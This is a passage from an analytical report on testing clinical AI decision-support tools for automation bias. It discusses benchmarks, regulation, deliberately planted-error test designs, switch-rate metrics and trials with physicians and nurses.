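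The benchmark's own comparator is a hypothetical doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better. The comparison is a useful reminder that inaction can harm patients, but it sets a weak standard, since a real primary-care doctor would have looked something up or tried a treatment.

NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues tried a range of weights and chose the lowest ones at which the ranking of models stayed stable after small changes to the weights. That's a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but the weights weren't chosen on moral grounds. They give no reason to believe that three moderate harms are as bad for a patient as one severe harm, so a hospital shouldn't copy them into its own safety claim.

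Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 (the strongest model under the study's instructions in April 2026) and two with anything they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores above both their actual scores and GPT-5.4's. The analysis of the chats measures missed benefits, because it counts appropriate actions that either the physician or GPT-5.4 included and the other left out. A hospital worried about induced errors would want a count of the harmful suggestions that physicians adopted.

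*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) also tested the AI alone, in this case on advice to patients. It examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, giving 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that the reference standard classed as emergencies. The cases it under-triaged included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The tool did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke, according to *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates. The odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the text played down the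 symptoms.

The 52% has no comparator, though it is alarming enough that it would be reasonable to demand an explanation from the maker. If someone was about to leave for the hospital and stays at home on ChatGPT Health's advice, the advice has induced an error, but not if they were going to stay at home anyway. The vignettes can't show how many people are in each position. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician and one of Wu's co-authors, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that performance in real-world triage is the decisive test for such tools. In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, lists children's care, medication safety and use in languages other than English among the areas for further work, so a safety claim based on these vignettes shouldn't extend to them.

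### Why a minimum accuracy is not enough

A buyer might prefer a single accuracy figure above which any system is acceptable. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, derives such figures from a simple model:

*error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)*

In the model, reliance (the probability that the nurse follows the AI) rises with the AI's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a complete novice on complex tasks, reliance is about 0.94 when the AI is right about 90% of the time, and the predicted error rate drops below 10% once the AI's accuracy reaches 89.4%. On simple tasks, a nurse with ten years' experience has a predicted error rate below 10% once the AI's accuracy reaches 80.6%.

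Tajima's reliance data come from members of the public recruited online, not from nurses. The nine data points are from three experiments in which participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity, choosing them on theoretical grounds and then varying them to see how much they mattered. At least some of the experiments measured agreement with the AI rather than deference to it. Tajima therefore calls the thresholds illustrative and puts more weight on their order than on their values.

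The formula also assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. Tajima analyses a second version that includes the errors nurses make when they override. If the novice is right 70% of the time on her own, the same coefficients give a required accuracy of about 0.91.

Even with perfect data, the 0.894 accuracy threshold would be of little use to a hospital. If nurses followed the AI every time, keeping errors below 10% would require an accuracy of 0.90, so for novices the reliance model changes the required accuracy by less than one percentage point. The threshold therefore nearly restates the 10% target. That target also has no comparator. A 10% error rate would be an improvement on a ward where nurses now err in 15% of decisions, but seriously worse on one where they err in 5%. Systems A, B and C would all meet the threshold, even though they induce very different numbers of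 errors.

### What regulators ask about over-reliance

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to be aware of over-reliance and to disregard or override its output. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The law firm Freshfields includes medical devices among the products with the later date, so the duties would probably apply to the ward's score from then. Freshfields adds that the obligations themselves have not changed.

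People who are able to stay aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. A provider could arguably meet the wording with a clear notice and an override button, even if nurses still accepted most of the wrong advice.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance is not legally binding and does not set out how to test a device. It says more than Article 14 about how over-reliance arises, stating that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent and citing a 2004 conference paper. For software that is to stay outside device regulation, it recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients and describe how the software performed in validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the output point out missing, corrupted or unexpected input data, which might help a nurse notice that somebody has entered another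 patient's blood pressure. The closest it comes to asking for evidence about users is a statement that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, to check that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. One of the FDA's examples suggests that the prediction horizon matters, since software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, while similar software with a longer horizon may not face enforcement.

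The other is whether software should offer one recommendation or several. The previous guidance, from 2022, warned that automation bias may be more likely with a single output than with a list of options, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reported at the time. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That may be sensible when the software is right, but if it has wrongly ruled out other options, the clinician will see one answer and no sign that there were others. A developer relying on this exemption would do well to test those cases with real users.

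Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance sets a maximum rate of harmful switches or a margin for extra harm. A hospital that wants either limit has to state it in its own safety claim, and preferably in the purchase contract too.

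## Building test cases in which the AI is right, mediocre and wrong

To check a limit on harmful switches, evaluators need to see people receive wrong advice many times. Wrong advice will be rare in ordinary cases, and the more accurate the AI is, the more cases they will need.

### Too few errors in a random sample

Suppose the deterioration score is wrong for 5% of patients, and evaluators pick 20 past patients at random and show their cases to 50 nurses. On average the set contains one error, and it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none. One error would produce 50 responses, all about the same patient. If that error were obvious, the score would look safer than it is.

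Screening is a more extreme case. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of seven studies published between 2019 and 2022, put the false negatives of AI mammogram readers at 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the threshold for flagging an image. If those are shares of all examinations, a random sample would need about 42,000 mammograms to include 50 false negatives, even at the higher rate.

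Evaluators should oversample cases the AI gets wrong. To do this, they run the current version of the AI on a large pool of past cases with known outcomes, separate the cases it got right from those it got wrong, and draw a chosen number from each group. They should also sort the cases by how well people do on them unaided, so that the test has enough cases where the AI could lead nurses to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and enough where it could do the reverse. The test also needs cases that both the nurses and the AI usually get right, because without them nurses would soon notice that the score was often wrong.

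Oversampling cases where the AI disagrees with the reference answer also oversamples mistakes in the reference answers. Suppose that in 10,000 yes-or-no cases the AI is wrong in 5% and the reference answer in 2%, independently of each other. They will disagree in about 680 cases, and the AI will be right in about 190 of those. More than a quarter of the supposed AI errors would be correct advice, and a nurse who followed it would be scored as making a harmful switch. Experts should therefore recheck every case before it enters the test.

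Many outputs are neither right nor wrong. For a patient who went to intensive care six hours later, a risk score of 90 out of 100 was right and a score of 10 was wrong, but a score of 55 gave the nurse very little information. A language model's advice is similarly mediocre if it lists the correct diagnosis third or recommends the right drug at a poor dose. Evaluators need mediocre cases because a middling score may still reassure a nurse who was about to call the doctor. They should set the boundaries between right, mediocre and wrong before they see any nurse's answers.

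### Natural, edited and simulated errors

Natural errors, meaning mistakes the system really made, are the most realistic test material, and the mix of errors strongly affects the results. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false positives when the finding was a benign macrocalcification (a coarse calcium deposit), but only 21% when it was a benign mass. Evaluators who planted mostly calcifications would conclude that readers are good at catching the AI's errors.

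In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) point out the drawback of using a model's natural errors: the cases it gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. A blurred X-ray, for example, can be hard for both the software and the radiologist to read. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, and readers followed 70% of its false negatives. We can't tell from that figure how many of those readers would have missed the same finding without the AI. Evaluators who use natural errors therefore also need results from readers working without the AI on the same cases.

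Edited output is real output that the evaluator has changed, for example by turning a score of 80 into 20. Editing lets the evaluator test severe errors that the system has not yet made, or has made too rarely to collect. But the result can depend largely on which edit the evaluator chooses. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Catching an error often made no difference to the experts' own ratings, which they revised in 21% of instances with a planted error and 17% of instances without one. So if a nurse remarks that a score looks odd, the evaluator still needs to record her final decision. With a language model, the evaluator must also rewrite the reasoning to fit the new answer, because an explanation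 that supports a different diagnosis would give the error away.

With simulated advice, the evaluator writes all the output without using a model. The evaluator can then show half the nurses a high score for a patient and the other half a low score for the same patient, so any difference in their decisions comes from the advice. Edited output also allows this comparison. But the errors in simulated advice may be unlike those of any real system.

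When a test is meant to support a claim about a particular version of a product, most of the wrong cases should probably be natural errors, with edited ones added to cover dangerous failures missing from the natural errors. Simulated advice is more useful for general questions, such as whether people become less careful as errors become rarer.

Wrong advice about a written case can't directly hurt a patient, but the evaluators are still deceiving the nurses, and a trainee could learn a planted error and repeat it on the ward. Evaluators should obtain consent that covers the deception and tell each participant afterwards which advice was wrong. Nobody should give planted advice about a real patient.

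Evaluators can hide test cases in live work if the patients are fictitious. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists had consented and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study. The researchers gave the images invented names and blocked them from official reports, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. The study planted only cases, but an evaluator could use the same method to plant wrong advice too. The method would not work for the night nurse, who sees patients in person.

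### Difficulty, severity, time pressure and practice

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks they thought easy than when it failed on hard ones. Wrong advice on an easy case early in a session could therefore make nurses suspicious of all the advice that follows. Evaluators should randomise the order of cases and analyse each nurse's first error separately, since on the ward most errors will come after a long run of good advice.

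Evaluators should set a quota for severe cases. If one patient in fifty has sepsis, a random set of thirty patients will usually contain one or none. The test set should include enough sepsis cases, some with correct AI advice and some with wrong advice, to report the results for sepsis separately.

Test conditions also tend to be too comfortable. A nurse in a quiet room at eleven in the morning has no competing tasks or time pressure, and she isn't at the end of a shift. People are less likely to catch a system's errors at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Evaluators could give her only as much time per patient as she has on the ward, interrupt her with other work and hold some sessions after a night shift. They could also have a second group do the same cases without the pressure, to measure how much of the error the pressure causes.

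Practice cases can make users rely on the AI more or less. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Check the box!*, on AI in personnel selection, cites research in which users who had seen the system make errors in training later checked its output more often. No set of practice cases is neutral, so the practice session should copy the training the hospital will give, including ten flawless examples if the vendor's demonstration has them.

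### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, have developed Joint Activity Testing, a method built around varying how well the AI performs. In 2025 they published in *npj Digital Medicine* a large study that used the method. They describe the study for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), and their university gives further details in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

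The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. There were four versions of the display:

- no AI help
- an AI prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
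- AI annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The researchers built an AI early-warning tool to resemble those in use, and included cases where it did well, cases where it was mediocre and cases where it did badly. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale of about ten points. They performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who became emergencies and low for the others.

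Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

These percentages describe changes in the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and of stable patients, so a result can be "120% worse", which would be impossible for a measure such as the share of patients diagnosed correctly. In an invented example, the average concern without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A result 100% worse reduces it to 0, so the ratings no longer separate the two groups. A result 120% worse makes it −0.6, which means participants are slightly more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

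The misleading predictions worsened the nurses' performance on cases they found easy without AI, so a test built only from cases that are hard for people would not have detected this effect.

The sample is unusually large, but ten cases are few to divide between good, mediocre and bad AI performance, so the result may partly depend on the particular patients. Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern rather than deciding whether to call a doctor. The two ranges come from the extremes of AI performance, so they show how much the tool can help or mislead. A hospital can't use them to work out whether its patients would be better off, because that depends on how often the AI is right.

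### From test results to field conditions

A test with extra errors makes the AI look worse than it would in use, so evaluators have to reweight the results. If *e* is the AI's error rate in the field, then

*net effect = (1 − e) × gain when right − e × loss when wrong*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even error rate, *e* = gain / (gain + loss). Above that rate, people make more errors with the AI than without it.

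In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a machine-learning model with hospital clinicians. The clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% to 81% where the model's predictions were mostly right and fell from 62% to 50% where they were mostly wrong. The gain of 5 points and the loss of 12 would cancel out if 5/17, or 29%, of the predictions were wrong. The AI's overall effect therefore depends on the mix of cases. With the same clinician responses, it would lower accuracy by 3.5 points if half the predictions were wrong and raise it by about 3.5 points if 9% were wrong.

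However, the model was right on about 91% of the first group of predictions and 10% of the second, so both figures mix the effects of right and wrong advice. If right advice has the same effect in both groups, and so does wrong advice, we can separate the two effects by solving 0.91*g* − 0.09*l* = 5 and 0.10*g* − 0.90*l* = −12, where *g* is the gain from right advice and *l* is the loss from wrong advice. The gain is then about 6.9 points and the loss about 14.1, which moves break-even to 33%.

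| AI error rate | Net effect using 5 and 12 | Net effect using 6.9 and 14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | +3.5 points | +5.0 points |
| 26% | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50% | −3.5 | −3.6 |

The table includes a row for 26% because that was roughly the model's error rate over all 135 predictions for the trial's 45 patients. At that rate, the benefit is small enough to be uncertain, since the gain and the loss are both imprecise estimates.

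*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats an older estimate that automation can be worse than none when its reliability falls below 70–75%, which is an error rate above 25–30%. The match with 29% is probably a coincidence, because the break-even error rate depends on how much people lose from wrong advice relative to what they gain from right advice, which varies with the task. In the experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people looked for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around its suggestion. People whose AI was right half the time scored 87%, compared with 80% for people without it. The aided group came from a more select pool of online workers, which may explain some of the difference, but a wrong box is also very quick to check.

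The net effect is an average, so it can hide severe cases. Suppose the score is wrong for 9% of all patients but for 40% of those with sepsis. If accuracy rises by 5 points when the score is right and falls by 12 when it is wrong, the net effect is a gain of 3.5 points overall but a loss of 1.8 points for sepsis. The evaluator should therefore calculate the net effect separately for each serious condition, using the AI's error rate for that condition. If the hospital gives each point lost to wrong advice three times the weight of a point gained, the break-even error rate falls from 29% to 12%.

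### When users seldom meet an error

The formula also assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same when *e* changes. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters gives reason to doubt this. An evaluator who shows nurses wrong advice in half the cases may teach them to check the advice.

Matzen and colleagues varied the accuracy of their simulated AI from 50% to 95% over 120 images. When it was right 80% of the time, participants correctly rejected 97% of its false boxes and found 67% of the targets it had missed. When it was right 90% of the time, they rejected 89% and found 52%. Overall accuracy still went up, because there were fewer errors to catch. But this drop in error-catching did not hold up well in three later experiments, and in one of them people with the 90% AI caught more false boxes than people with the 70% AI. Matzen and colleagues suggest that less careful participants may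 be the reason. The individual figures are also noisy, because at 90% accuracy each person in the first experiment had only four false boxes and four missed targets to catch.

Other research mostly supports this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them, and a twenty-minute test would hardly capture this decline. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Users of a very accurate system might therefore miss more of its errors and still reject a good deal of its correct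 advice.

A test set with too many sick patients causes a related problem, because a nurse who sees emergencies in half her test cases will probably miss fewer of them than she would on the ward. Evans and colleagues hid 50 cancers in normal screening work, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, and the study concerns rare disease rather than rare AI errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in image labelling, where misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common.

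By the formula, if the AI has an error rate of 9% and adds 5 points to accuracy when it is right, the loss from wrong advice would have to grow from 12 points to about 51 before the AI did more harm than good on average. People would then get only around 11% of the wrong-advice cases right, compared with 62% alone, so complacency is unlikely to reverse the average result for a system this accurate. But it could easily push induced errors over a set limit, because a loss of 24 points instead of 12 doubles the harm from each piece of wrong advice.

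Evaluators can measure the effect by giving two groups of nurses the same 4 cases with wrong AI advice, mixed with 6 cases with correct advice for the first group and 36 for the second. If the second group catches fewer errors, its results better indicate how nurses would perform on the ward. A second group of 100 nurses would have to read 4,000 cases in total to produce 400 responses to wrong advice. For error rates far below 10%, laboratory sessions become too long, and evaluators would have to spread the cases over weeks or months of ordinary screen work, as Evans and colleagues did.

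## Measuring how often people follow wrong advice

A nurse who leaves a deteriorating patient alone after seeing a falsely low score might have left him alone anyway. To count her decision as a harmful switch, evaluators need to know what she would have decided without the score. They can ask for her decision before showing her the score, or give the same case to other nurses who never see it.

### Asking twice or comparing groups

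In a before-and-after design, the nurse reads the case, records a decision, sees the score and decides again. Evaluators can see every time a nurse changes her decision. Each nurse is compared with herself, so differences in skill matter less and the test needs fewer people.

A nurse who records a decision before seeing the AI's score is probably slower to abandon that decision. On a ward where the score appears as soon as she opens the chart, she may never form a view of her own. A design that asks for a decision first is therefore likely to understate how often nurses would defer in normal use. The *ChatBench* results are consistent with this, since GPT-4o's lead over the weaker model was smaller among users who had tried the question before consulting the chatbot.

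People also change their answers when they look at a case again. If 40% of nurses abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, but 5% would have abandoned it on a second look without advice, the advice accounts for only about 35 percentage points. Evaluators can measure the second-look rate by asking for a second answer on some cases without showing advice.

A longer gap between the two answers makes people less attached to the first one but adds noise. In a colonoscopy experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without seeing the AI's diagnosis, then did so again with it at least two weeks later. Some of their changes must have been ordinary inconsistency rather than a response to the AI. Researchers could measure how much by repeating a few cases within the unaided session.

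In a randomised design, different people see the same case under different conditions. Suppose a sick patient has a falsely low score. Of 100 nurses who don't see the score, 80 call the doctor. Of another 100 who do see it, 52 call. The score apparently stopped 28 of the 80 who would otherwise have called, so the harmful-switch rate is 35%.

With this design, evaluators can show nurses the score exactly as the hospital would, without asking them to commit to an answer first. But it reveals only the net change. Suppose the low score led 30 nurses to wait when they would otherwise have called, but made two suspicious enough to call when they would otherwise have waited. Evaluators would see a net change of 28 and couldn't tell which nurses had switched. They also need many people per case, because a chance difference between the groups looks the same as an effect of the advice.

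Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated switching from both kinds of experiment. For experiments with separate groups, they took the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI on a case and calculated what fraction of that disagreement disappeared among people who saw the advice. If all the unaided people already agreed with the AI, they set the fraction to zero. This matters for safety because it counts cases in which nobody could make a harmful switch as cases in which everybody resisted. It would be better to leave such cases out of the average.

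The randomised design is usually the better basis for a claim about a product in use, because it doesn't change how users normally work. A smaller before-and-after test can then show which users change their answers and on which cases.

### Choosing the denominator

The two rates that evaluators need are:

*helpful-switch rate = helpful switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right*

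*harmful-switch rate = harmful switches ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong*

Schemmer and colleagues use the same cases for their two measures of appropriate reliance. One is the helpful-switch rate. The other is the share of right answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, which is 100% minus the harmful-switch rate.

The harmful-switch rate can look much lower if researchers use a larger denominator. In the example above, 28 of the 80 nurses who had been right switched, which is 35%. Dividing by all 100 nurses who saw the wrong score gives 28%. If each nurse also saw one patient with a correct score, dividing by all 200 responses would give 14%. All three figures are accurate, but only the 35% measures how often wrong advice overturns a right decision.

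The rates also exclude some deference. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from a language model has deferred, but the definitions classify the switch as neither helpful nor harmful. The switch may still hurt the patient if the new diagnosis leads to a more dangerous treatment. Evaluators should therefore count these switches separately in open-ended tasks.

### Following more or judging better

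Suppose a new screen raises the helpful-switch rate from 70% to 90% and the harmful-switch rate from 40% to 70%. Users now accept more right advice and more wrong advice, so the two rates on their own don't show whether users have become better at telling them apart.

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a user distinguishes right advice from wrong advice and how readily she accepts advice overall. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to her, and that she accepts any advice that seems convincing enough. Right advice tends to seem more convincing, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the difference between how convincing right and wrong advice seem on average, in standard deviations. The measure *c* shows how convincing advice has to seem before she accepts it.

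Berger and colleagues apply the standard formulas to switch rates, treating helpful switches as "hits" and harmful ones as "false alarms":

*d′ = z(helpful-switch rate) − z(harmful-switch rate)*

*c = −½ [z(helpful-switch rate) + z(harmful-switch rate)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28. Switch rates of 70% and 40% give a *d′* of 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78. Rates of 90% and 70% give 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76. Discrimination has hardly changed, but *c* has fallen from −0.14 to −0.90, which means users accept advice much more readily.

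These are the rates for systems B and C in the earlier three-system example. A warning that made C's users behave like B's would reduce both induced errors and helpful switches, and the hospital might well want that trade. But it should not claim that the warning taught anyone to spot bad advice. To support that claim, it would need something like a helpful-switch rate still at 70% and a harmful-switch rate down to 20%, which gives a *d′* of 1.37.

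This method can make people look able to tell good advice from bad when they are only responding to doubt about their own answers. The two rates come from different cases, because switching can help only where the person was wrong and harm only where she was right. People are usually less sure of their wrong answers. For example, a nurse might ignore whether the score is plausible and follow it whenever she feels unsure. If she feels unsure in 70% of the cases she gets wrong and 40% of those she gets right, she will have the same rates as B's users and a *d′* of 0.78.

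That nurse does know when to doubt herself, which is useful. But her *d′* would drop in a test full of cases where people are confidently wrong, and it doesn't show that she would notice an absurd score. Evaluators can check for this by asking people how confident they are before they see the advice, and comparing the two rates among people with similar confidence. They can also show right advice to some people and wrong advice to others on the same case, so that both rates come from the same patients.

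Small samples can produce extreme estimates. If a nurse receives four pieces of wrong advice and rejects them all, her measured harmful-switch rate is zero and her *d′* is infinite. Evaluators should pool results across people, or use a statistical model that does so, and always publish the counts behind the rates.

### Experiments with wrong advice in medicine

*Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, as mentioned in the discussion of practice cases. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, and less experienced readers found it harder to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Experience therefore seems to offer some protection, which is a reason to report results for trainees and specialists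 separately.

Without unaided readings of the same images, the drop in accuracy can't be turned into a harmful-switch rate.

The evidence on language models comes mainly from a trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

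Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). With error-free advice, the physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% with flawed advice.

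The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than the difference between these averages. If the 73.3% covers all six cases, and the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, 23 points lower than the group with error-free advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors can't have misled physicians who never read them, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger still.

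### What the missing groups would show

The physicians in the comparison group also used ChatGPT, but without the errors in its advice. The trial therefore measures how much those errors worsened the physicians' performance. It does not show whether physicians do worse with ChatGPT than without it, because every physician in the trial used it.

The gap between the groups doesn't establish how many harmful switches occurred, although the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias. Suppose that physicians working alone would have scored 62% on the three altered cases, and that right advice would have raised this to 85%. Physicians who received wrong advice and ignored it completely would still have scored 62%. The gap would be 23 points, as in the estimate above, without any harmful switches, because the physicians given wrong advice would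 only have missed the benefit of right advice.

I doubt this is what happened, since some of the physicians surely adopted the planted errors, but we can't tell from the trial how many did.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection: wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken note from a colleague may also go wrong, so a drop in scores after wrong advice from ChatGPT is not evidence of a bias towards *automation*. To settle both questions, a trial would need four groups working on the same cases:

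- no advice
- right advice from the AI
- wrong advice from the AI
- the same wrong advice, attributed to a human colleague

Comparing decisions made with wrong AI advice to decisions made without advice measures the harm done when people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Comparing them to decisions made when the same advice is attributed to a colleague shows whether people are more easily misled when they think the advice comes from a machine.

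The objection is right about what the trial can prove, but it matters less to a hospital than to a psychologist, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment is harmed just as much even if a colleague's mistake would have had the same effect. The objection matters more when the hospital decides how to prevent these errors. If doctors accept any fluent and plausible argument, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI may do little, and better ways of checking a diagnosis would also help with colleagues' mistakes.

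Sánchez is similarly cautious, concluding that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### West Point cadets and the public

An experiment outside medicine did include human advisers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the public in 2022.

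Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

On the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but those percentages include trials where the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

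Even these figures probably understate the harmful-switch rates. The paper describes the 1,592 trials it counts as ones where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 702 people doing five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, we would expect only about 1,560 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant. The cadets' total also matches this kind of estimate. So the count seems to include trials where the participant already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

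The same problem affects the other main finding, that both groups rejected right advice about equally often (45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets). If a participant who already had the right answer and kept it counts as rejecting right advice, those figures are a poor measure of algorithm aversion.

The comparison with human advisers gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Members of the public switched after 12.1% of AI recommendations and 11.1% of those from a human analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%, and neither difference was statistically significant. But these figures combine right and wrong advice, so people could still respond differently to an AI's mistakes than to a human's. Cadets responded more to how well a source had been tested than to whether it was human or AI, switching after 8.5% of recommendations from thoroughly tested sources and 4.6%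 of those from sources still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice trials right against 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusted for practice performance and background in AI, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Selection into West Point, or the three years between the surveys, could explain the difference just as well.

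The experiment measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers, so the experiment could not detect omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or show how often people would have changed their answers on a second look. A hospital ward that relies on alarms would also need a test in which the alarm sometimes fails to sound.

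### Training and traffic lights

Training is the most obvious remedy, but the Qazi trial can't show whether it helps, because every physician in the trial had been trained. They still did worse with flawed advice, which is sometimes used as an argument against training. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or far worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation, because all of its participants had been trained too.

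To find out whether training works, evaluators should randomise people to receive it or not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They need to report both switch rates, because the training may only make people distrust all advice. Medical schools that are introducing such training are well placed to run this test. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then do an exercise with a chatbot. A school could run the test by having half the class do the exercise before the lecture.

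A hospital can also give users information about each piece of advice when they need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

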